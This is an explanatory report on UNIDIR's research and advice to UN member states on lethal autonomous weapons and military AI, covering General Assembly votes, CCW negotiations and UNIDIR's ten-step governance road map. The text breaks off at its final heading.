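# UNIDIR's research on autonomous weapons and military AI for the UN General Assembly

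## What is UNIDIR, and what is the General Assembly discussing?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an institute in Geneva that studies disarmament, arms control and international security for the UN's member states. Since 2023, those states have discussed two topics related to weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) in the UN General Assembly, where all 193 have a seat. The first is lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The second is what the UN calls AI in the military domain, which covers every military use of AI, from logistics and intelligence to targeting. UNIDIR researches both topics and advises states on them, but it has no vote.

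### An institute inside the UN

The institute originated in the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, where states recognised that the UN's disarmament machinery, including research, needed strengthening. According to a short history by UNIDIR, the Assembly took up a French initiative later that year and asked the Secretary-General to report on how to set up a research institute under UN auspices. The entry *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)* in UIA's directory of international organisations gives 1 October 1980 as the founding date. The Assembly approved the institute's statute on 17 December 1984, and it took effect two weeks later. The statute tasks the institute with "independent research on disarmament and related problems", particularly problems of international security.

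The UN describes UNIDIR as an autonomous institution within the organisation. The institute's research is its own, but its autonomy has limits. According to UNIDIR, the Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting a board of trustees, and the director runs the institute under the board's general directives. Robin Geiss, the director since April 2021, also reports to the Assembly every year on past work and on the next year's plan and finances. The board reviews that plan and the budget. Its fifteen members include a Chinese diplomat, the head of a Moscow research centre and the American arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller.

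UNIDIR is less independent financially, because it gets only a modest sum from the UN's regular budget and has to raise the rest. UNIDIR's *Funding and support* reports an income of $12 million from 44 donors in 2025 and a need for $16.9 million in 2026. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed in 2025. Donors since 2023 include Austria and Mexico, which want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia, which do not. This range of donors makes it hard for any one government to control the institute, but it does less to stop donors from influencing its work by choosing which projects to pay for. UNIDIR asks for multi-year funding with few or no conditions, citing an appeal by the General Assembly.

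Outsiders easily confuse UNIDIR with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which also works on disarmament and is one of UNIDIR's donors. UNODA is part of the Secretariat, the UN's civil service, and organises the meetings that the Assembly orders. For example, the Assembly told UNODA to support a three-day meeting on military AI in 2026 and write a factual summary afterwards. UNIDIR has no such duty, and governments don't negotiate there. Its researchers can propose a definition or a rule, but states don't have to respond.

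### How the First Committee works

The Assembly assigns disarmament to its First Committee, which includes every member state. Each autumn, states submit draft resolutions there, more often in groups than alone. Austria and 30 co-sponsors, for example, submitted the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons. Its symbol, A/C.1/80/L.41, stands for First Committee, eightieth session, draft 41. Delegations debate the drafts and then vote, sometimes on single paragraphs before the whole. The committee then sends the full Assembly, known as the plenary, a report recommending that it adopt the drafts. A draft becomes an Assembly resolution only after the plenary also votes to adopt it.

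The same states vote in committee and in plenary, so the second vote seldom changes the result, but the numbers shift because some delegations miss one vote and attend the other. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported 156 votes for the 2025 autonomous weapons draft in committee, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. The plenary vote a few weeks later was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Comparisons between years therefore need to use counts from the same stage.

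Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, even when they are strongly worded. In 2025 the Assembly "demanded" human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, all nuclear powers and permanent members of the Security Council, were among the nine that voted against.

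A resolution can assign work to the UN's own staff. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report or order a meeting. The result goes to the First Committee the next year, and the resolution's sponsors propose a new draft that builds on it. The Assembly's discussions of autonomous weapons and military AI have both grown this way. In each case, a request for views led to a report and then to a few days of talks.

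The same cycle can also repeat without progress. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee closely, calls it a "resolution-generating machine" whose texts return year after year. For example, a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East passed the plenary by 179 to 1 with 3 abstentions in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023*, and by 176 to 1 with 3 abstentions in 2024, according to the group's list for that year. In 2025 it passed by 173 to 3 with 3 abstentions. The committee acted on 63 drafts in 2025, 49 of them by recorded vote, so a delegation with a small staff has a lot to read in a few weeks.

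### The two tracks

The table lists the main steps on each track. Votes are given as for, against, abstaining. "CCW" marks steps taken in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a separate treaty forum.

| Date | Track | Step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | LAWS | First Assembly resolution (78/241) asks the Secretary-General for a report on states' views |
| December 2024 | LAWS | Resolution 79/62 calls for consultations in New York |
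| 24 December 2024 | Military AI | Resolution 79/239 asks the Secretary-General for a report |
| May 2025 | LAWS | Informal consultations in New York |
| 1 December 2025 | LAWS | New resolution, plenary vote 164–6–7 |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI | Resolution 80/58, plenary vote 167–5–5, orders a three-day meeting |
| 15–17 June 2026 | Military AI | Informal exchanges in Geneva |
| 5 September 2026 | LAWS (CCW) | Expert group agrees a text |
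| 29 October 2026 | LAWS | First Committee vote 163–5–9 |
| 21 November 2026 | LAWS (CCW) | Review Conference extends the work to 2028 |

UN documents give two different dates for resolution 80/58. The meeting page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs gives 1 December 2025, the day of the plenary vote. The Office's April letter inviting states to the exchanges (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2026) gives 5 December, and many later accounts repeat that date.

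The CCW had discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade before the General Assembly took up the subject. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how the talks expanded in 2025 from Geneva, where the CCW meets, to New York. This brought in countries that have never joined the convention, which 128 states have ratified, compared with the Assembly's 193 members. The Assembly's 2025 resolution left the CCW talks in place. It encouraged further exchanges among states and called on the convention's parties to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, and China, Türkiye and Poland abstained.

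A year later, in October 2026, the sponsors brought a firmer draft to the First Committee. It called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", and 163 states voted for it, with 5 against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and 9 abstaining. The count comes from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, which links to the UN's recording of the vote. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the slow pace of the talks. The draft received seven more votes in favour than the previous year's did in committee, but eight more states voted, so the share in favour stayed at 92 per cent. The sponsors lost no visible support by using firmer wording, but they did not win over the main opponents either. There is no confirmed count yet for the plenary stage.

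The military AI track is newer, and its requests are milder. It grew out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started outside the UN in 2023. Governments meet there with companies and researchers, and their agreements are voluntary. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, then brought the subject to the Assembly through resolution 79/239. The Secretary-General's first report on military AI followed in 2025, and UNIDIR sent in its own submission that year.

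In resolution 80/58, the Assembly ordered the Geneva exchanges, where states were to discuss the report, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps. It also opened the exchanges to regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and industry. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the June meeting the first such gathering under UN auspices.

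The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against resolution 80/58 in 2025, joining Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation as calling the text the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The delegation objected to where a meeting might lead, since the resolution contained no binding rules. UNODA's summary of the exchanges was due before the First Committee in autumn 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the committee voted on a successor to resolution 80/58 that autumn, or with what result.

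### The expert group and the Review Conference

Most states say they would like any binding rules on autonomous weapons to be written under the CCW. The 1980 convention is a framework for separate protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. There are five protocols, the latest from 2003. Unlike an Assembly resolution, a protocol binds the states that accept it. But the parties to the convention decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision, which six governments could not do in the Assembly.

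In 2023 the parties to the CCW told their Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already good enough to start negotiating from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) shows how this group of countries grew over the following year.

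The expert group reached agreement on 5 September 2026. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a text defining LAWS and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition is not legally binding until states put its elements into a legal instrument and accept it.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to make the next decision. It had two proposals to consider. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending in a draft protocol. The United States and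 Russia had already made clear that they preferred discussions and guidelines to negotiations and a protocol.

The agreement reached early on 21 November, after a night of bargaining, was weaker than either proposal. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, described the outcome more favourably in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Both accounts can be true, because an instrument need not be a treaty. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, and Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for opening treaty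 negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Large majorities in the Assembly had not persuaded the few holdout governments, whose consent the CCW requires.

UNIDIR reaches diplomats in three ways. It publishes reports that delegations can draw on when they write statements and drafts. Its staff brief delegations directly. It also convenes meetings where officials talk with people who have no seat in the First Committee, including the companies that build the technology. In October 2026, while the committee was in session, Geiss announced another such meeting, a forum on military AI, at a UN press conference. The forum was to bring together "actors from every relevant sector and all over the world", according to *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

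## What has UNIDIR's research found and recommended?

UNIDIR's researchers have studied autonomous weapons mainly to understand how they fail and how the law of war applies to them. They have gone further on military AI more broadly, advising governments on what to do. Their fullest advice is a ten-step road map, which the institute sent to the Secretary-General in 2025 in response to resolution 79/239.

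### How autonomous weapons fail

An autonomous weapon selects targets using data from its sensors. In *Known Unknowns* (2021), Arthur Holland Michel, then an associate researcher at UNIDIR, argued that these data must be complete, relevant and accurate, and must match the data for which developers built and tested the system. In war they often don't, because battlefields are harsh and change quickly, and the enemy has reason to deceive the sensors. A system that did well in trials may therefore do worse in combat, and no one can predict every way it will fail. Holland Michel called such failures "known unknowns" because a commander can be sure that some will occur without knowing which.

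He reached this conclusion by analysing common problems with data and tracing how they cause failures. He then considered the legal and operational consequences and some possible remedies. This kind of analysis can show that failures will happen, but not how often. In UNIDIR's announcement of the report (2021), Holland Michel called autonomous systems unique among complex weapons because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This probably overstates the difference, since engineers miss some faults in ordinary weapons too.

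International humanitarian law (IHL) requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, before they strike. If trials are a poor guide to combat, a commander has less to base those judgements on. UNIDIR (2021) included the study in a digest for the CCW expert group that year. AI has changed a great deal since then, but newer models have not removed the gap between test data and field data on which the argument depends.

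### How the law applies

States agree that IHL applies to LAWS. In *The Interpretation and Application of International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 background paper for UNIDIR, Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska summarised what states, scholars and other experts who take part in the international talks have published about how it applies. They found that these views were hard to compare and that some rules of IHL had received little attention. Participants also often proposed measures to protect civilians without specifying whether the law already required them.

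That last finding matters for any negotiation because two delegations can endorse the same limit, such as one on how long a weapon may operate unsupervised, and still disagree about whether IHL already requires it. If IHL does require it, a state that ignores the limit is already breaking the law, whereas a state can ignore a limit that is only good practice until a treaty makes it compulsory.

The law is easiest to apply where armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons so far. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that armed forces are loosening these limits on where they use the weapons and what they target. It also worries about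 swarms and the use of AI in targeting.

UNIDIR has tried to make the legal discussion more concrete. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (2025), Yasmin Afina's companion study to the background paper, ends by discussing the value of scenario-based exercises. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) describes a compendium of 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, which the institute published in July 2026. Each scenario comes with legal questions that UNIDIR deliberately leaves unanswered. Officials can work through a scenario within their own government or with other governments, and compare their readings of the law without revealing secrets. The compendium could expose disagreements that don't show in general statements, but only if governments share their answers.

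### What counts as military AI

Two UNIDIR studies from 2023, both listed in a digest of the institute's publications (UNIDIR, 2023), provided a basis for its wider work. Sarah Grand-Clément's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* surveyed military uses of AI other than weapons. Ioana Puscas's *AI and International Security* covered risks and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce mistrust between states. Both researchers later helped write the 2025 submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

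In that submission, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues start with the word "military", because countries use their armed forces differently. Some use them only to fight wars, while others also send them to police borders or deliver medicines to rural areas. The authors propose four categories of operation.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Armed conflict | Wars between states; conflicts involving armed groups |
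| Other operations requiring force | Counter-piracy, counter-terrorism, counter-insurgency |
| Support to national security | Support for law enforcement, border security, protection of critical infrastructure |
| Military assistance | Peace operations, disaster relief, evacuation of civilians, search and rescue |

The first category differs legally from the others because IHL governs armed conflict. But an operation can change category while it is under way, as when counter-terrorism violence grows intense enough to become an armed conflict. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore doubt that the distinction is much use in practice outside legal assessments. They want a broad definition so that no state feels left out, though this also gives any UN process a lot to cover.

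### Six groups of uses and three of challenges

The submission sorts the uses of AI into six groups:

- **Command and control:** software that helps commanders analyse targets and compare plans.
- **Information and intelligence:** finding patterns in satellite images, sensor data and intercepted communications.
- **Advanced autonomy:** drones that keep working without a radio link, and tools for cyber defence and attack.
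- **Logistics:** predicting when equipment will fail, or routing supply convoys.
- **Training and simulation:** war games with realistic opponents.
- **Other support functions:** recruitment, medical diagnosis, finance and procurement.

Most of these uses involve no weapon, but some still affect who gets killed. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest, for instance, that software could combine a bomb's blast radius with population density and the time of day to advise whether a strike would be proportionate. They present this as a way to improve compliance with IHL, but they cite no trial in which commanders with such a tool caused less harm than commanders without one.

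The first group of challenges is technological. Data can be scarce or biased, and even a model's operators may not understand how it works. Adversaries can corrupt the training data or cause a finished system to misclassify its inputs. Some operators add errors by trusting recommendations too readily, and others by ignoring good ones.

The security challenges in the submission come largely from Puscas's study. The best known is the "flash war", in which two automated systems react to each other so fast that a crisis escalates before anyone can intervene. This is plausible, but the submission gives no estimate of its likelihood. Other concerns are that fear of falling behind will push governments to deploy untested systems, that armed groups will adapt commercial tools, and that AI-generated disinformation will confuse civilians and troops.

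The last group covers law, policy and ethics. States disagree on whether existing law is enough and on what "meaningful human control" would require. When Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote, no UN process dealt with military AI as a whole, so specialist bodies each discussed a part of it. The ethical concerns include handing life-and-death decisions to algorithms and building social prejudices into targeting.

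### The ten-step road map

Step 1 is for the UN's member states to set up a process on military AI under UN auspices. Persi Paoli and colleagues give it five possible tasks, which states could take up separately or together:

- **(a) Core principles.** States would agree on general principles of responsible military AI, drawing on texts they have already accepted elsewhere.
- **(b) Voluntary norms.** Later, they would develop the principles into norms or guidelines for the development, deployment and use of military AI. These could take the form of a code of conduct or a political declaration, with technical documents on matters such as testing. The model is the UN's Programme of Action on small arms.
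- **(c) Confidence-building measures.** States could exchange information, give notice of certain exercises that involve AI, and report accidents and near misses. Experts from different armed forces could also share safety practices.
- **(d) Outside participation.** Companies, researchers and civil society would have a formal part in the discussions.
- **(e) Capacity-building.** A common programme would help countries acquire the skills and institutions to use the technology lawfully, and to take part in making the rules.

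For the principles, the authors cite UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the UN's Global Digital Compact and the guiding principles on LAWS agreed under the CCW as proof that consensus is possible. The first two deal mainly with civilian technology, where governments have less to lose by agreeing. The CCW principles are better evidence, although states have since disagreed for years about what should follow from them.

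Steps 2 and 3 concern regions, and the rest concern governments and their armed forces:

2. Use regional bodies, such as the African Union, to discuss military AI and develop measures suited to local conditions.
3. Start dialogues between regions, so that they can learn from each other.
4. Write and carry out a national strategy on AI in security and defence.
5. Set up permanent oversight bodies and review processes, including legal reviews.
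6. Keep detailed logs, publish what security allows, and make clear that commanders are responsible for the AI systems under their command.
7. Set standards for the quality, security and handling of data.
8. Manage each system's risks from design to retirement.
9. Train personnel in the technology's limits and in the law and ethics of its use.
10. Revise doctrine, operating procedures and rules of engagement to take account of AI.

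Governments can begin steps 4 to 10 without waiting for anyone else. Step 1 needs agreement among states that are divided on whether the UN should discuss the subject. The road map has no deadlines or cost estimates, and it gives a small defence ministry little guidance on which of the seven national steps to take first.

### One mistake, followed through the scheme

Persi Paoli and colleagues give an example of biased data. In some cultures, people commonly carry arms. An intelligence system trained without data from those cultures may identify these people as threats.

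If most of the armed people in a system's training data were fighters, the system will learn to treat a rifle as a sign of hostility, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. Under Step 7, developers would collect representative data and record where it came from. A buyer who checked the record could then see if a region was missing.

The system might still pass its tests. According to the submission, a system approved for the desert may not work in snow. Here only the customs could be different, which is harder to notice than a change in landscape. If an ally bought the system based on the original tests, the ally would have to assess the risks again under steps 8 and 9 and teach operators what the tests had covered.

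Legal review might not catch the problem either. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. Software that only flags people for an analyst may not count as any of these. Step 5 would help by extending similar reviews to AI-enabled capabilities generally, once during development and again before deployment. States haven't agreed on how to review an algorithm, or how often to repeat the review as the system changes.

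Suppose an analyst trusts the flag, a commander orders a strike, and a farmer dies. Under step 6, the commander is responsible, as they would be for a human subordinate's actions, and investigators can consult logs and technical experts. The company that built the system is harder to hold responsible, because public international law mainly addresses states and individuals. Persi Paoli and colleagues mention contract law and due diligence as possible ways to do so. They leave open how much a commander must have known to be at fault, which could decide the case if the error was one of the unforeseeable failures Holland Michel describes.

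### Voluntary norms or binding rules

Step 1(b) is the most contested part of the road map. In a separate paper, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) distinguish hard law, which has legal force, from soft law, which shapes behaviour without it. The proposed norms are soft law, so a state that broke them would face criticism but would not violate a treaty.

Campaigners and the ICRC want more than that for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) calls for an international instrument that prohibits some of these weapons and restricts others. In *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the human rights group Privacy International argues that a binding instrument should include strong safeguards for personal data. Such weapons can use biometric, commercial and social-media records to identify people, and the group regards privacy and data protection as existing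 human rights obligations. UNIDIR's road map covers privacy in step 7, but as one item in the guidelines that defence organisations should write for themselves.

Persi Paoli and colleagues reply that voluntary norms would not stop states from negotiating treaties on specific uses, such as LAWS. They expect a general framework to help, because specialist forums could then concentrate on their own subjects. In a later edition, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) add that the norms could "provide a solid foundation for future multilateral instruments".

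This is legally correct, since states can have both. The political risk is that governments opposed to a treaty, such as the United States and Russia, will offer the norms as a substitute. Goussac and Pacholska's findings also help show a risk to existing law. If states don't specify which safeguards IHL already requires, they may list a legal duty among voluntary measures and make it look optional. Drafters could reduce this risk by marking each norm as a restatement of existing law or an addition to it.

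Yet a voluntary approach may be the only option for military AI as a whole. A single treaty would have to cover both targeting software and payroll systems, and the United States has objected even to holding talks. The case for binding rules is stronger for particular uses, especially autonomous weapons, where many countries already want them.

### What the submission rests on

The submission's subtitle describes it as an "evidence-based" road map, and most of that evidence is UNIDIR's own earlier work, including literature reviews, regional consultations with governments, and meetings of experts. The reference list names 18 publications by the institute and one outside publication, which two of the submission's authors wrote. These sources are useful for learning what officials and specialists worry about, but weaker as independent confirmation because the same small group of researchers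 often wrote both the citing and the cited work.

None of the evidence in the submission measures how military AI performs. It includes no error rates for fielded systems and no count of accidents. It also doesn't compare countries that have ethics boards or national strategies with countries that don't. Some of this information is secret, and many of the policies are too new to evaluate. The recommendations are mostly sensible precautions, but Persi Paoli and colleagues have not shown that following them reduces harm.

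According to the published edition, Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and Microsoft fund the UNIDIR programme that produced it. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the process to which UNIDIR was contributing. They would probably welcome a standing UN process, but this doesn't show that they influenced the advice. The edition's disclaimer attributes the views to the individual authors, not to UNIDIR or the UN.

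### The reports of 2026

Three reports from autumn 2026 address parts of the road map. The first, *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), was published on 18 September and is relevant to the voluntary norms and confidence-building measures in step 1. In it, UNIDIR looks for lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building in the UN's work on cybersecurity, where states have already agreed on voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Cyberspace is a closer precedent for AI than small arms are, since software is easy to copy and hard to inspect, and private companies build much of it. It is also a useful test of the dispute over soft law, because states have had years to follow or ignore the norms.

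On 19 October UNIDIR published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), which expands step 4 with technical, legal and political considerations for governments. It had circulated *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* in 2024, when it found that most national AI policies left out defence or barely mentioned it, and only a handful of strategies had a section on the subject.

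The third report, *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examines the capabilities of AI agents, the risks they pose to international security and ways to govern them. UNIDIR's notice for an event during the First Committee's session, *From intelligence to agency* (2025), defined agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives and act on their own to achieve them. In the 2025 submission, Persi Paoli and colleagues gave such agents only one sentence, as a prospect "on the horizon" that made flash wars more plausible. Agents are now in ordinary use. They make step 6 of the road map particularly difficult, because a commander who approves an agent's objective has not approved each action it takes to get there, and may learn of some of them only from the logs.

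## How does UNIDIR brief states, and have they followed its advice?

UNIDIR advises governments in writing before they send their views to the UN, and in person at UN meetings and regional consultations. On military AI, states have since done part of what its road map recommended first. They held a three-day meeting under UN auspices in June 2026, and that October the First Committee voted for a "structured dialogue". There is little evidence that UNIDIR caused this, because the governments behind the resolutions were already working towards UN talks when the institute submitted its advice.

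### The briefing note and the Secretary-General's report

In December 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI, and he invited governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to send in their views. In March 2025 UNIDIR published a briefing note by Persi Paoli and Afina to help governments write theirs. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), UNIDIR's list of its publications on the subject, the note contains background, considerations for states and a reading list drawn from UNIDIR's research and selected outside publications. UNIDIR wanted the Secretary-General's report to be as "diverse and geographically representative as possible".

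UNIDIR was therefore helping governments answer a question that it was also answering itself. A ministry that worked through the reading list could easily repeat UNIDIR's ideas in its reply, and the Secretary-General would receive them as that state's views. This influence would be hard to detect, since the ministry would have no reason to say where the ideas came from.

The Secretary-General's 151-page report came out on 5 June 2025. The UN library's catalogue lists 36 contributors: 31 states, the European Union, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the ICRC, Microsoft and UNIDIR, which submitted the road map by Persi Paoli and colleagues. China, Russia, India, Israel and Iran all contributed, but the United States is not on the list. About half the states are European and only Egypt is African, so the briefing note did not produce the geographical spread UNIDIR hoped for.

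### Side events and regional briefings

Each autumn UNIDIR holds side events during the First Committee's session, such as its 2025 event on AI agents. These are not part of the committee's proceedings, so a delegate can ask a basic question without putting a government's position on record. UNIDIR (2024) also offers quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups, the blocs in which member states coordinate. It lists them among its training courses, next to a disarmament orientation course. Because they are quarterly, the briefings can reach delegates outside the busy weeks of the session. Neither the side events nor the briefings end in a vote or an agreed text, so their effect is difficult to trace.

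Geiss also held a press conference at UN headquarters on 20 October 2026, ten days before the committee voted on military AI. He warned that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in the nuclear domain. ABC News also quotes him as seeing "a growing realization" that now is the time to act. He admitted it was hard to assess how close the world is to machines acting outside human control.

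### The regional consultations

UNIDIR has had longer conversations with officials away from New York. Five regional consultations took place in 2024, before the second REAIM summit in Seoul, and UNIDIR set out their main outcomes in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. In 2025, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised five more, in partnership with France, Kenya and Pakistan, to prepare for the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. UNIDIR facilitated the discussions, and Afina wrote the resulting report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

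The five consultations in 2025 covered the same topics, with small changes for local conditions. Participants discussed their national policies, what they thought of the first two summits and what they wanted from the third. The organisers also sought the views of companies, campaigners, academics and international organisations from each region. Afina's report then considers how armed forces could apply principles of responsible AI throughout a system's life, including how they should respond to incidents and manage crises. It ends with states' priorities, "both within REAIM and beyond", and recommendations.

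The report combines participants' views with some of UNIDIR's own observations. It is therefore UNIDIR's interpretation of what governments want, and no government has endorsed it. UNIDIR also had an interest in the outcome, because its road map recommends regional discussions of this kind.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, UNIDIR and regional partners held a separate series of consultations in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore on how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Most participants were legal, policy and defence experts affiliated with governments, and a few were scholars. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier for officials to be frank, but outsiders can't check which government held which view. Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application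 of IHL to LAWS* came out of these meetings.

### UNIDIR's speakers at UN meetings

UNIDIR researchers Ioana Puscas and Shimona Mohan spoke at the Assembly's consultations on LAWS in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Puscas opened the session on security, and Mohan spoke second in the session on technology. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the speakers in each session but does not include their remarks.

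Fifteen states spoke in the session that Puscas opened and eight in the one on technology. Seven states, including Austria, Mexico and Nigeria, spoke in both. The main opponents of a treaty, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, spoke in neither, although all five had spoken a day earlier, when the chair of the CCW expert group gave a briefing. Their delegates may still have listened to UNIDIR's researchers.

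UNIDIR had a larger role in the plans for the June 2026 exchanges on military AI. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the programme, lists two UNIDIR speakers, more than for any other research institute or company. Afina was to speak in Session 3, on current developments, with a researcher from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and a director of the Turkish defence company HAVELSAN. Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, was the only speaker listed for Session 11, on "existing and emerging normative proposals".

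Session 11 was the most relevant to the road map. Delegations were to discuss which proposals for norms already existed, how to develop them and how to avoid fragmentation. UNIDIR's road map was one of those proposals, so UNODA had asked one of the road map's lead authors to introduce the debate, with no second speaker to offer a different view. The programme is only a plan, so it doesn't record what Persi Paoli or Afina said.

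Some of UNIDIR's collaborators were also on the programme. Netta Goussac, who co-wrote the institute's background paper on IHL, was to speak for the law firm Lexbridge about procurement. Michael Karimian of Microsoft, which partnered with UNIDIR on its AI roundtable, was to speak about design and testing. According to UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026*, the institute scheduled its own conference to follow the exchanges so that delegates could stay in Geneva for both.

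### The June 2026 exchanges

The 13 sessions began with general statements, limited to three minutes per delegation, and a discussion of basic terms such as "military domain". UNODA then devoted three sessions to the life cycle of a military AI system. The first covered design, development and testing, the second deployment and use, and the third everything from sale and procurement to taking a system out of service. Other sessions covered capacity-building and how AI combines with cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear technology. On the last day, participants were to present their own initiatives, discuss proposals for norms and consider next steps.

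Klare reports that many participants, including governments and campaigners, argued that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for informed human judgement, which increases the risk of unintended escalation and civilian deaths. They also feared more errors and malfunctions, and weaker compliance with humanitarian law. Most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare, but many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

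Klare gives the Maven Smart System as an example of the technology under discussion. American forces had used it to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. The United States did not attend the exchanges, so other governments could not question it about using the system. Russia did attend, although it had voted against holding the meeting.

Participants' proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, in Klare's words. The meeting reached no consensus, though participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-jin, a South Korean ambassador, proposed that states use the following months to work out what the Assembly should do next.

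In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) saw the exchanges as a possible step towards a permanent forum that could bring scattered initiatives together and include every state. They expected this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules jointly. UNODA's summary for the First Committee had to be factual, so the office could only record what states had said and left any recommendation to the sponsors of the next draft.

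### Comparing the road map with the resolutions

The table compares step 1 of the road map with paragraphs 9 and 10 of resolution 80/58, as quoted by UNODA. In those paragraphs, the Assembly decided to hold the exchanges and specified who could take part. "Partly adopted" means that states agreed to discuss a subject but not to produce anything on it.

| Road map, step 1 | Paragraphs 9 and 10 of resolution 80/58 | Result |
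|---|---|---|
| A process under UN auspices | One three-day meeting in 2026 | Partly adopted |
| (a) Core principles | States to discuss "existing and emerging normative proposals", with no task of agreeing on principles | Partly adopted |
| (b) Voluntary norms | The same discussion, with no task of drafting norms | Partly adopted |
| (c) Confidence-building measures | No mention | Absent |
| (d) Outside participation | "Full participation" for academia, civil society and industry, among others | Adopted for this meeting |
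| (e) Capacity-building | No mention | Absent |

The marks for (a) and (b) are generous, since a single discussion of proposals falls far short of agreed principles or a code of conduct. But the marks for (c) and (e) understate what states discussed. UNODA's programme included a session on capacity-building and put confidence-building measures on the agenda of two other sessions. In explaining the capacity-building session, UNODA noted that states had already identified both subjects as areas for cooperation "in a variety of forums".

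*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), citing a South Korean government announcement, reports that the First Committee went further on 30 October 2026, adopting a successor to resolution 80/58 with 171 states in favour. The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, which sounds closer to the standing process that UNIDIR recommended than a single meeting was. But a dialogue could cover all five of the road map's tasks, (a) to (e), or none of them, so the phrase alone does not show that states have adopted any of them.

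### Did UNIDIR's advice make the difference?

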